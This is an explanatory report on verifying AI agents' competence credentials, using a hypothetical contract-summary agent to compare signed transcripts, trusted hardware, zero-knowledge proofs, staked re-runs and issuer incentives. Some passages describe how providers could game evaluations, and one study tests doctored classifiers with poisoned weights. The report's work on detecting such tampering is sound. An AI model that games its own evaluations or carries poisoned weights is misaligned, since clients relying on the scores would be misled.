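| Test date | 2 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 2 December 2026, or any earlier change of configuration |
| Evidence | Hash of the test record and where an auditor can request it |
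| Revocation | Address where clients can check for withdrawal |
| Signature | Issuer's signature over all the entries above |

The definition of a correct result can affect the score as much as the agent's skill does. Agent B might have scored 94 percent if the lawyers had checked only who indemnifies whom, and perhaps 70 percent if they had also required every exception. Two issuers could honestly publish scores that far apart for the same agent.

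The credential counts declined tasks separately because they harm the client less than wrong answers do. Mittal classes an honest refusal as useful, since the client can then turn to another agent or a lawyer, whereas a wrong summary that looks right goes into the contract review. An agent with 182 correct, 1 declined and 17 wrong has the same reliability as Agent B, but it is a worse choice for the law firm because more of its failures are wrong answers.

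The cost limit also prevents a mismatch between the test and paid work. Without it, a provider could let its agent write ten summaries during the test and submit the best, then have it write only one for paying clients. Clients can use the limit to check that the price they are offered is enough to get the performance stated in the credential.

Software can compare most of these entries with the job. For instance, if a clause and its definitions total 9,500 tokens, the planning agent can detect that the test did not cover inputs that long. But a person at the law firm has to decide beforehand whether the laboratory's definition of a correct summary is good enough.

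### One overall score or several narrow ones

From the figures above, Agent B is right on 91 percent of clauses overall, but on 97 percent of one-way clauses and 82.5 percent of mutual ones. In a one-way clause, only one party promises to cover the other's losses, while in a mutual clause both do, often on different terms, so an agent has more chances to confuse the two promises. A law firm whose clauses are four-fifths mutual should expect Agent B to be right on about 85 percent of them.

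However, narrow claims need larger tests. The interval for the 80 mutual clauses runs from 73 to 89 percent, twice as wide as the interval for all 200. If a client with an unusual job can't find a narrow test, a general score is better than nothing.

Narrow claims also give a provider more numbers to choose from. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of clause, and an issuer tests it on 20 kinds with 50 clauses each. The agent has a 63 percent chance of getting at least 45 out of 50 on one or more kinds by luck. If the provider advertised only that result, the agent would appear to be a specialist that is right 90 percent of the time. An issuer can prevent this by putting every result from the test in one credential, as in the example.

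Clients and issuers also need to use the same names for narrow tasks. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, arranges capabilities in paths that run from broad to narrow, such as workflow, approval, invoice. A search for approval agents also finds those that handle only invoices, but a token signed for invoice approval does not cover approval in general. Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, take the names of medical tasks from SNOMED CT, an established clinical vocabulary. Neither format includes a score. Mittal warns against making such vocabularies too formal, because similar schemes for web services in the 2000s required so much formality that they never caught on. For contract work, a short list of clause types would probably be enough to start with.

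### What a provider can keep secret

Providers have reasons to withhold parts of this credential. Agent B's instructions may be the main difference between it and a competitor on the same model, and naming a cheap model would reveal the provider's costs. The law firm mostly needs to know whether the configuration is still the one the issuer tested, and a hash can help it check this without revealing the contents.

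A hash protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. If the model is one of 30 on the market, anyone can hash all 30 names and look for a match. The provider should therefore add a long random number to the name before hashing it, and reveal the number only to an auditor.

Li and colleagues keep full credentials in separate storage and put only hashes and basic status information on a blockchain. Their prototype hashes a sorted list of the names of an agent's capability classes. There are only nine classes, which allow 511 combinations, so an ordinary computer could try them all in well under a second and find the one that matches a hash. This does little harm if the capabilities are public anyway, but hashing a model's name in the same way would not hide it.

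A client needs to see some of the laboratory's 200 clauses to judge whether they resemble its own contracts, but publishing all of them would help providers prepare for the next test. The laboratory could publish a few sample clauses, describe the rest, and keep the full set for auditors, who can check it against the hash.

Some credential systems, such as AgentDID, also let an agent reveal some attributes and keep others private. That suits the model's name or the provider's address, but not the test results, because Agent B's provider could show its score of 116 out of 120 on one-way clauses and leave out its score on mutual ones. An issuer should ensure that the results, the sample sizes and the limits of the test can only be shown together. If the law firm needs more detail, the laboratory could issue a fuller credential for that firm alone. Rodriguez's tokens support this with an optional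 field that names the intended recipient, and any other client must reject the token.

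## Testing an agent and proving that the test took place

Agent B's credential rests on a test that nobody at the law firm saw. The signature shows that the laboratory reported a score of 182 out of 200, but a laboratory could sign that score without running the test. Starting from an ordinary test, an issuer can offer better evidence in four ways: publish a record that others can re-run, run the test inside protected hardware, attach a mathematical proof, or let other parties repeat the test with their own money at risk.

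### How the issuer runs the test

The laboratory first gets Agent B's exact configuration from its provider and hashes it. Before the first run, the laboratory publishes a hash of the 200 clauses with their reference answers, and another of the grading rules. If it later dropped the hardest clauses or changed the rules to accept looser summaries, the hashes would no longer match.

The provider must not see the clauses in advance. The laboratory can easily ensure this by running the agent on its own machines. If the provider runs the agent, the clauses reach the provider's servers with the first requests, so the laboratory will need new clauses for the next test.

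Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so Agent B can get a clause right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Suppose it gets 170 of the 200 clauses right every time and 10 wrong every time, and is right 60 percent of the time on the other 20. It will average 182 correct, but a single run can easily give anything from 178 to 186. The laboratory should therefore decide beforehand how many runs to make and report them all, rather than repeat the test until the agent scores 186 and then stop.

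Adding clauses to the test improves precision more than repeating it on the same ones. With these numbers, one run over 200 clauses measures Agent B's reliability to within about 4 points either way. Five runs over the same clauses narrow the margin only to 3.5 points, because repetition averages out random variation in the agent's answers but not the variation that comes from the laboratory's choice of clauses. One run over 1,000 different clauses would narrow it to 1.8 points.

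Two lawyers then grade the summaries without knowing which agent wrote them, and a third settles any disagreement. The laboratory keeps a transcript of every request, tool call, and summary, along with the cost of each summary and the lawyers' verdicts.

### A signed transcript that others can re-run

The transcript is the easiest evidence to provide. The laboratory hashes each entry together with a long random number, so that nobody can guess its contents. It then hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The laboratory puts the final hash in the credential and signs it. If an auditor asks to see clause 137, the laboratory can show that the entry belongs to the signed record by supplying at most eight other hashes, while keeping the remaining 199 clauses secret.

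The auditor can recompute the hashes in moments to confirm that nobody has edited the record since the laboratory signed it. To check the verdicts, a lawyer has to grade some of the recorded summaries again. To check whether the summaries came from Agent B at all, the auditor has to run the agent on the same clauses, which costs about as much as the original test. This works for a model of any size, as long as the auditor has access to it. Until somebody reruns the agent, the client has to trust that the laboratory did not invent the record.

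A re-run will seldom reproduce the summaries word for word, even with the random choice of words switched off. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. The rounding depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. A difference in rounding can change one word, which can alter every later one, so the auditor has to compare scores instead. A re-run with 179 correct summaries would be consistent with the laboratory's 182, but one with 120 would not. The auditor therefore couldn't detect a laboratory that had turned three wrong summaries into correct ones.

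Auditors who want a closer comparison can use TOPLOC, a method Solberg describes. The machine that runs the test hashes features of the model's intermediate values, and an auditor who has the same model can then check, approximately, whether the machine did that computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts all the intermediate values into a Merkle tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds. The server then reveals the values along one path through the network, together with the weights involved (also called parameters, the numbers a model learns in training). The client needs only a commitment to the model (a fixed fingerprint, like a hash), and its check takes about 12 milliseconds. The evidence is about 3.4 megabytes. Each check discloses a little of the model, though, and one path covers so little of the network that a single check would usually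 miss tampering in a few places.

### A test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. The signing key is built into the hardware, and the hardware's owner cannot extract it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used a TEE to evaluate models whose developers and auditors don't trust each other. Applied to Agent B, their procedure would look like this:

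1. The TEE starts from a published program and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a hash of the program together with the new public key.
2. The provider and the laboratory each check that signature with the hardware vendor's public key, and compare the hash with that of the published program. The provider then encrypts its model so that only the TEE can read it. The laboratory does the same with its clauses and its grading program.
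3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test in a sealed-off area and computes one overall score.
4. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the grading program and the test data. The attestation goes into a public log.

A client checks one signature and compares a few hashes, which takes almost no computation. The process hides the model from the laboratory and the clauses from the provider, which is hard to do any other way.

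The cost comes from running the model. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sending it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the overhead at 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the ordinary processor. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens per second and the GPU 202. At those speeds, 40,000 tokens, enough for 200 short summaries, would take six hours in the enclave and just over three minutes on the GPU.

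Some GPUs now have their own protected mode. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using such a GPU would reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build that version. They also note that a model too large for one protected GPU could not yet be split across several.

Fitting the model into the enclave's memory required compressing it to four bits per weight. The compressed model correctly answered 51.4 percent of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU correctly answered 58.9 percent. The two also had different input length limits, which may explain part of the gap. A TEE can optionally compress the model first and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. That statement doesn't show that the two versions perform equally well, so a credential should treat them as different configurations.

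The law firm's task is harder to grade inside the TEE than multiple-choice questions, because a program has to do the grading instead of the two lawyers. The prototype graded summaries with a program that measures how similar each one is to a reference text. A summary that swaps the two parties would probably score well, because it contains almost the same words as a correct one. The laboratory could instead require Agent B to name the parties, the losses and the maximum amount in separate fields, and have the program compare these with the lawyers' answers. Or the TEE could sign only the summaries and the lawyers could grade them afterwards, but the client would then have to trust the lawyers' signatures as well.

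If Agent B sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, the TEE can attest that Agent B's control code ran and which answers it received, but not which model produced those answers.

The client also has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype, and hope that nobody has broken the hardware. Researchers have published attacks on several makes of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, interrupt the computation at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about where its data sits in memory. Because an attestation includes a hash of the TEE's software, clients can refuse versions with known flaws. A laboratory could also run the test on two makes of TEE, and a client that required both attestations would be safe unless both makes failed. However, breaking either one could leak the model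 and the clauses.

### A mathematical proof of the score

A zero-knowledge proof requires no special hardware from the provider. It proves that a computation was correct while keeping the private inputs, in this case the model's weights, secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents the first full demonstration of such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model.

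The provider first converts its model into a long list of arithmetic conditions, which all hold only if every step of the computation is right. From these it generates a large proving key, which it keeps, and a small verification key, which it publishes. It then runs the model on the test as usual. For each answer it computes a proof, which includes the answer and a hash of the weights. Anyone with the verification key can check each proof, confirm that the hash is the same throughout, and count the correct answers. The provider can also prove the count, so that only the final score becomes public.

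In 2024 this was far too slow for real language models. The largest model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving each token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that rate, proving the 40,000 tokens of Agent B's test would take three and a half years of computing, although many machines could share the work. South and colleagues suggested giving clients the answer at once and the proof later, or proving only answers that a client challenges.

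Memory was as much of an obstacle as time. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the toolkit behind the 2024 experiments, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when a model represented each token by more than 512 numbers, which is small for a language model. *NanoZK* avoids this by proving each layer of the model in separate parts, with a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also divides the model but proves only some of the pieces. In a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the system committed to the values at the boundaries of all 163 pieces, then proved two fixed pieces and three chosen at random. If a provider had replaced the whole model, nearly every piece would be wrong and the proofs would almost certainly expose the change. If it had tampered with only one of the 161 pieces outside the fixed two, the three random picks would find it about 2 percent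 of the time. The run covered at most eight tokens. The proofs took 21 minutes, but running the model in the required arithmetic took 97.4 percent of the total time, which implies roughly 13 hours.

Solberg's *Sable* covers the whole computation. It proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The table compares these results with a measurement of zkLLM, an earlier proof system for language models. The tests ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

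| Source | Model size | What it proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, using zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces, at most eight tokens | 21 minutes | 46 seconds |
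| Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

A test like Agent B's is now affordable. Suppose Agent B ran on Qwen2.5-32B, and each clause with its definitions and summary came to 4,096 tokens. Solberg puts the cost of each proof at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so proofs for all 200 clauses would cost about $13. They would take five hours to produce on one GPU and fill 28 gigabytes, and a client would need an hour on one processor core to check them. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company that built the system, but has released the code and the scripts for every measurement.

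Each *Sable* proof, however, discloses a little about the computation, so it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or a hundred tests of this size. *Sable* therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. By Solberg's account, it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for some of the law firm's clauses, at about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof checks only the next token after those 1,024, but an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. A provider can make at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the secrecy of the weights is in doubt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit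 by masking the weights with fresh randomness in every proof. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

Both *Sable* and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the proof doesn't work if rounding changes from run to run. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. If Agent B's provider serves the original model to clients, the proven score is for a slightly different agent.

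These proofs also cover only the model, not the rest of the agent. If Agent B searches the contract, calls the model three times and merges the answers, someone still has to prove or attest the search and the merge. Only the provider has the weights, so it has to compute the proofs itself and sees all of the laboratory's clauses. The laboratory would therefore need new clauses for every test and a deadline too short for the provider to prepare special answers.

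### Re-running the test with money at stake

If nobody wants to pay for proofs or protected hardware, other parties can repeat the test, putting up money that they lose if they lie. The issuer signs and publishes its score and the hashes of the configuration and the clauses, and puts down a deposit, usually called a stake. Several re-runners put down their own stakes, repeat the test and sign their results. To prevent copying, each re-runner first publishes a hash of its result combined with a random number, and reveals the result only after all the hashes are published.

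When two parties disagree, a referee can find who is wrong without repeating the whole test. Both parties keep a hash of the computation's state after every step. They compare hashes at the halfway point to learn which half contains the first difference, then repeat the process within that half until they isolate a single step. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee recomputes that step, and whoever got it wrong loses the stake. Solberg notes that such schemes need a computation that always gives the same result, and at least one honest party with the model's weights. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, two honest parties could get different results, and one of them would lose its stake.

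A test is even harder to repeat if the agent uses live tools, because a web search can return different pages an hour later. The issuer would have to record what each tool returned and give the recording to whoever reruns the test. Anyone rerunning it also sees the clauses and needs access to the model, so this method suits public models and tests that the issuer doesn't plan to use again.

Using three re-runners makes the test four times as expensive. Repeating only some tests is cheaper but requires larger stakes. Suppose a false credential is worth $40,000 to the forger, and re-runners repeat one test in ten. The forger then keeps the $40,000 nine times out of ten, so the stake has to exceed $360,000 before forgery loses money on average. If the re-runners repeat half of all tests, a stake above $40,000 is enough. A public registry could hold the verdicts, and ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum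 standard for agents, includes a validation registry.

### Two designs for agents

*TessIndex* combines a TEE with staked verifiers. It has a shared library of predicates, each a standard rule for checking one kind of evidence, such as a purchase record. The agent's creator picks the predicates that match the claimed skill. The agent then carries out one example task inside a TEE and produces the evidence the predicates require, called "proof objects". Randomly selected verifiers check these objects against the predicates without repeating the task. If enough of them agree, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) stores the result with the TEE's attestation, and the agent receives the status "Verified".

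*TessIndex* also covers agents that rely on outside services. An independent notary can confirm which web address the agent contacted and the hash of the data exchanged. For Agent B, this would show that it had called a particular company's model service, but not which model the company ran that day.

A purchase leaves a record that a fixed rule can check. A summary of an indemnification clause is harder to check, because a rule could confirm that it mentions two parties but would need the right answer to tell whether the summary had swapped them. One task is also very little evidence. An agent that is right half the time has an even chance of passing, and by the confidence interval formula given earlier, one success in one attempt is compatible with a reliability as low as 21 percent. The creator also chooses the predicates, and a weak provider will prefer easy ones. *TessIndex* reports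 no measurements and leaves cost, speed and resistance to attacks, including those by corrupt verifiers, to future work.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance of a system that checks packaged skills before a shared registry accepts them. A skill can be a trained model or a set of scripts, and it comes with a description of what it does. A checking agent based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 compares the description with the skill itself. The blockchain stores only hashes, descriptions and the signed reports. The blockchain steps took milliseconds, and the checks took nearly all the time.

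If the skill is a model, the checking agent runs it in a sealed-off environment on the test set that the submitter named, and accepts it if the measured accuracy is close enough to the claim. Gao and colleagues tried this on 50 small image classifiers. Ten were doctored, for example with inflated accuracy figures, poisoned weights or a false account of their training data. The checking agent accepted all 40 honest models and caught all ten fakes. With only ten fakes, the same confidence interval allows a true detection rate as low as 72 percent. The researchers also made the fakes themselves, and a real cheat might try something else, such as training the model on the named test set.

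For scripts, the checking agent reads the description, lists the claims in it and looks for code that carries out each one. Gao and colleagues tried this on 171 skills from ClawHub, a public collection of skills for agents, which made 1,478 claims. The verdicts agreed with the researchers' labels 83.9 percent of the time and took about 5.4 seconds per claim. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses, was highest for claims about how to start the skill, at 0.98. It was only 0.50 for claims about behaviour, such as what the skill does when a step fails. Gao and colleagues blame vague descriptions for the low score and conclude that the system would also need to run the scripts to judge behaviour.

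The check on trained models is closer to what the law firm needs because it measures accuracy. The check on scripts, like a skill manifest in *InterSAGE*, could confirm only that the agent has code for the task.

### What each method proves

Any of the four methods can give a client evidence that a particular program got a particular score on particular tasks, although a signed transcript gives independent evidence only once somebody re-runs it. None of them shows that the tasks resemble the law firm's contracts, or that the lawyers' reference answers were right. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

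| Method | What it proves | What the checker computes | Cost | Largest model | Whom the client must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed transcript | The issuer vouches for this record, and nobody has changed it since | Hashes and a signature, or a full re-run | Almost nothing to sign; about one more test to re-run | Any that the auditor can run | The issuer, until somebody re-runs the test |
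| TEE | This program produced this score on this data | One signature and a few hashes | About 48 times a GPU in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | The hardware vendor, and the security of the hardware |
| Mathematical proof | A model with these weights produced these answers | The proof, in 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens with *Sable* | 41 to 50 times the computing time, according to Solberg | 32 billion parameters for whole replies; 400.7 billion for single tokens | Whoever vouches that the agent uses these weights, and for the rest of its code |
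| Staked re-execution | No party with money at risk successfully disputed the result | The whole test, or one disputed step | One more test for each re-runner | Any that the re-runners can obtain | At least one re-runner to be honest and to do the work |

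## Who issues credentials, and what keeps issuers honest

Even if a credential includes a complete transcript, the planning agent still has to trust the laboratory that signed it. The laboratory chose the clauses, hired the lawyers who graded the summaries and decided which results to publish. If Agent B's provider pays for the test and can go to another laboratory next year, the laboratory has a reason to make those choices in the provider's favour.

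*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) treats certification as a set of tools for making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent. The agent's user, the company that deploys it or an outside auditor could make these claims. They could cover which tools the agent can use, how capable it is after later modifications, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a job.

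Chan and colleagues propose, as a minimum condition, that a certificate contain only claims that somebody can feasibly verify, given the state of the science. They give the example of a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, which fails this condition. An issuer could certify "182 of 200 correct on version 1.3 of this test set", but not "never confuses the parties". Even an honest issuer would give the law firm a false sense of security by signing the second claim.

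They also point out that some clients can manage without an issuer. A company that buys software from an agent can run the code and reject it if it fails. The law firm can't check a summary unless a lawyer reads the clause, which is the work it wanted to delegate, so it depends more on the issuer.

### Who could sign

At least six kinds of issuer could sign Agent B's credential, and each has some reason to get the score wrong.

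| Issuer | Case for it | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Knows the configuration and can test every release | Earns more from a higher score |
| A registry or marketplace | Can give every agent it lists the same test | Earns money from listings or sales, and may offer agents of its own |
| A paid auditor | Specialises in testing and can serve many clients | Depends on fees from the providers it tests |
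| A public body | Needs no fees from providers | May face political pressure, and loses little if its tests are slow or out of date |
| An insurer | Pays when work it covers goes wrong | Cares mainly about the losses in its policies, and may keep its results from competitors |
| Other agents | Have worked with the agent on real tasks | May have the same owner as the agent, or compete with it |

A provider's own signed score still has some value because it is a specific claim that others can test. Mittal keeps it as one of three sources of evidence, alongside outside attestations and the client's own trial tasks, whose answers the client already knows.

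The design by Raskar and colleagues lets single companies, consortia or federated authorities issue credentials. It also allows for agent stores run by companies such as Salesforce, Google and Microsoft. A company that graded outside agents in its own store could be grading its competitors' products.

An insurer is the only issuer in the table that directly loses money when a score is too high. If it covered the law firm against wrong summaries and based the premium on an inflated score of 91 percent, it would charge too little. But a policy that pays only for losses above $50,000 gives the insurer little reason to count small errors.

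Other agents can review Agent B's work with few resources, but Mittal warns that agents with similar training data and instructions tend to fail on the same inputs. A reviewing agent that also confuses the parties would approve the incorrect summary.

### A seal that untrustworthy sites were more likely to have

The best evidence on paid certifiers comes from website privacy seals. TRUSTe (later renamed TrustArc) charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal that sites displayed on registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay both used one. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning about certifiers that are incompetent, serve the companies they should be checking, or don't check at all.

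*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites with and without the TRUSTe seal. Edelman matched about half a million of the most visited websites against TRUSTe's membership list and safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

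He did the same for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, a US network of local bureaus that handle complaints about companies.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

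Edelman shows that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By his figures, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which could fail an automated test in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis on only the sites with sign-up forms or downloads, controlling for traffic and type of site. The TRUSTe effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

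TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Those figures don't show that the successful applicants were better than sites that never applied. The scope of the seal, which concerned privacy and informed choice, was a stronger defence. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but SiteAdvisor would mark it down. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so he measured what they cared about.

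Lax checks attract dubious shops because they gain more from a seal than honest shops do for the same fee. A well-known honest shop already has its customers' trust, so a seal adds little, while a dubious shop that also passes can gain many new customers. In the terms of Mittal's model, c was close to zero because the seal cost an untrustworthy site almost nothing extra.

Edelman found several signs that TRUSTe's checks were lax. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and some of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card companies already required. It had revoked two seals in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to demand a change from a member. It also earned a fee only when it approved a site.

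In theory, visitors should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some visitors learned slowly and others never did. TRUSTe began with reputable members, and later members benefited from their good name. By his measure, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8 percent of members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006 were. (These figures cover all TRUSTe members, while the 5.4 percent covers only those among the most visited sites.) He judged past members by their current behaviour, so the trend reflects changes in membership and can't show whether members behaved worse over time.

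BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites the difference could be chance, and it wasn't statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants. A laboratory that pays two lawyers to grade every summary could also be slow.

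### Changing who pays the auditor

Edelman's study shows a bad arrangement, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a better one. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

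Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The changes were:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
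- Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

At the other plants, which kept the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent.

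Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat visits would still allow bribery. Repeat visits would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

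A registry of agents could copy most of this. It could charge every provider the same testing fee, pay the laboratories from a common fund, assign them at random and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five. The main obstacle is that the law required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, while Agent B's provider can move to a registry with easier rules. The arrangement would need either a registry that providers must belong to in order to stay in business, or a group of large clients that accept no other credentials.

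Because test results vary by chance, a single repeat test can't show that a laboratory added three points to a score. But over 50 repeat tests, chance would usually move the average difference by less than one point, so a laboratory that always added three would be detectable.

### Public logs

Mittal wants an issuer to act as a notary, who signs a record that others can check, rather than a judge, whose opinion they have to accept. He proposes a public log of attestations modelled on Certificate Transparency, a 2013 system for the certificates that confirm which organisation controls a web domain. Attackers had broken into some of the authorities that issue those certificates. Certificate Transparency put the certificates into public logs, which a domain's owner can search for any it never requested.

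A log of competence credentials would prevent a laboratory from quietly replacing an old score or showing different scores to different clients. But a false score is harder to recognise than a false web certificate. A domain owner can immediately recognise a certificate it never requested, but nobody can tell from the log that Agent B's score of 182 should have been 160. Checking the score requires repeating the test, which is expensive or impossible for some tasks.

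A log could also reveal when a provider has shopped around among laboratories for a good result. If an agent is right 85 percent of the time and its provider pays five laboratories to test it on 200 clauses each, the chance that at least one honestly reports 88 percent or more is slightly better than even. If every laboratory entered each test in the log before starting it, clients could see the other four results. The provider could still run private trials first, or have the agent tested under another name.

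Mittal concedes that a log can expose invented results but not a subtle bias in the choice of tests. In the credential described earlier, Agent B was right on 97 percent of one-way clauses and 82.5 percent of mutual ones. A laboratory that wanted to please the provider could test Agent B on 180 one-way clauses and 20 mutual ones, and it would score about 95 percent. Anyone who repeated that test would get about the same result. A client can detect the bias only by comparing the test's mix of clauses with the mix in its own contracts, so the credential has to state the mix.

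### Several issuers, accreditation and later results

Clients can also refuse to rely on a single issuer. In the design by Raskar and colleagues, a client can accept credentials only from issuers on its own list, or require at least two independent audits. If one laboratory in ten would sign a false score, two laboratories picked at random would both do so about one time in a hundred. A provider that picks both laboratories can remove this advantage by looking for lenient ones, so the client or the registry should choose at least the second. Two honest laboratories can also make the same mistake if both use a public test set with wrong reference answers.

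Accreditation adds a body that examines the issuers. It could check that a laboratory keeps its clauses secret and has qualified lawyers do the grading, which few clients could check themselves. Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation protects better against incompetence than against dishonesty, since auditors there had certificates and still filed false reports. Raskar and colleagues would let separate authorities, each responsible for one industry or region, recognise one another's issuers. A client would then depend partly on the weakest authority in the group.

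Mittal puts most weight on comparing an issuer's scores with agents' later performance. Suppose the law firm's lawyers check 100 of Agent B's summaries and find 80 correct. That is 11 points below the credential's score, a gap unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The laboratory might have inflated the score, but the firm's clauses might also be harder than those in the test, or the provider might have switched models. If the same laboratory's scores turn out too high for many agents and many kinds of client, inflation or biased tests become the more likely explanation.

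That takes time, and Mittal accepts that a provider and an issuer who collude can profit before clients have seen enough results. He limits the damage by treating attestation as a way to save money, so clients should be able to delegate safely without it. A client that stops trusting an issuer can go back to its own trial tasks, but by the time it discovers the problem, some wrong summaries may already be in finished contract reviews.

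### Bonds and liability

Mittal also suggests that issuers put up a bond, which is paid to a harmed client if a repeat test shows that the issuer inflated a score. If a false credential earns a laboratory an extra $1,000 and auditors re-test 5 percent of credentials, the bond has to exceed $1,000 ÷ 0.05, or $20,000, before forgery loses money on average. This assumes that the laboratory keeps its gain even when caught, unlike the forger in the earlier example of staked re-runs.

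The laboratory must put a separate $20,000 at risk for each credential. If one bond covered every credential it signed, the laboratory could forge 100, earn $100,000 and lose only $20,000. Separate bonds for 500 credentials would tie up $10 million. Large companies can afford such sums more easily than small laboratories, so separate bonds could add to a danger Mittal sees in attestation generally, that a few organizations end up controlling it.

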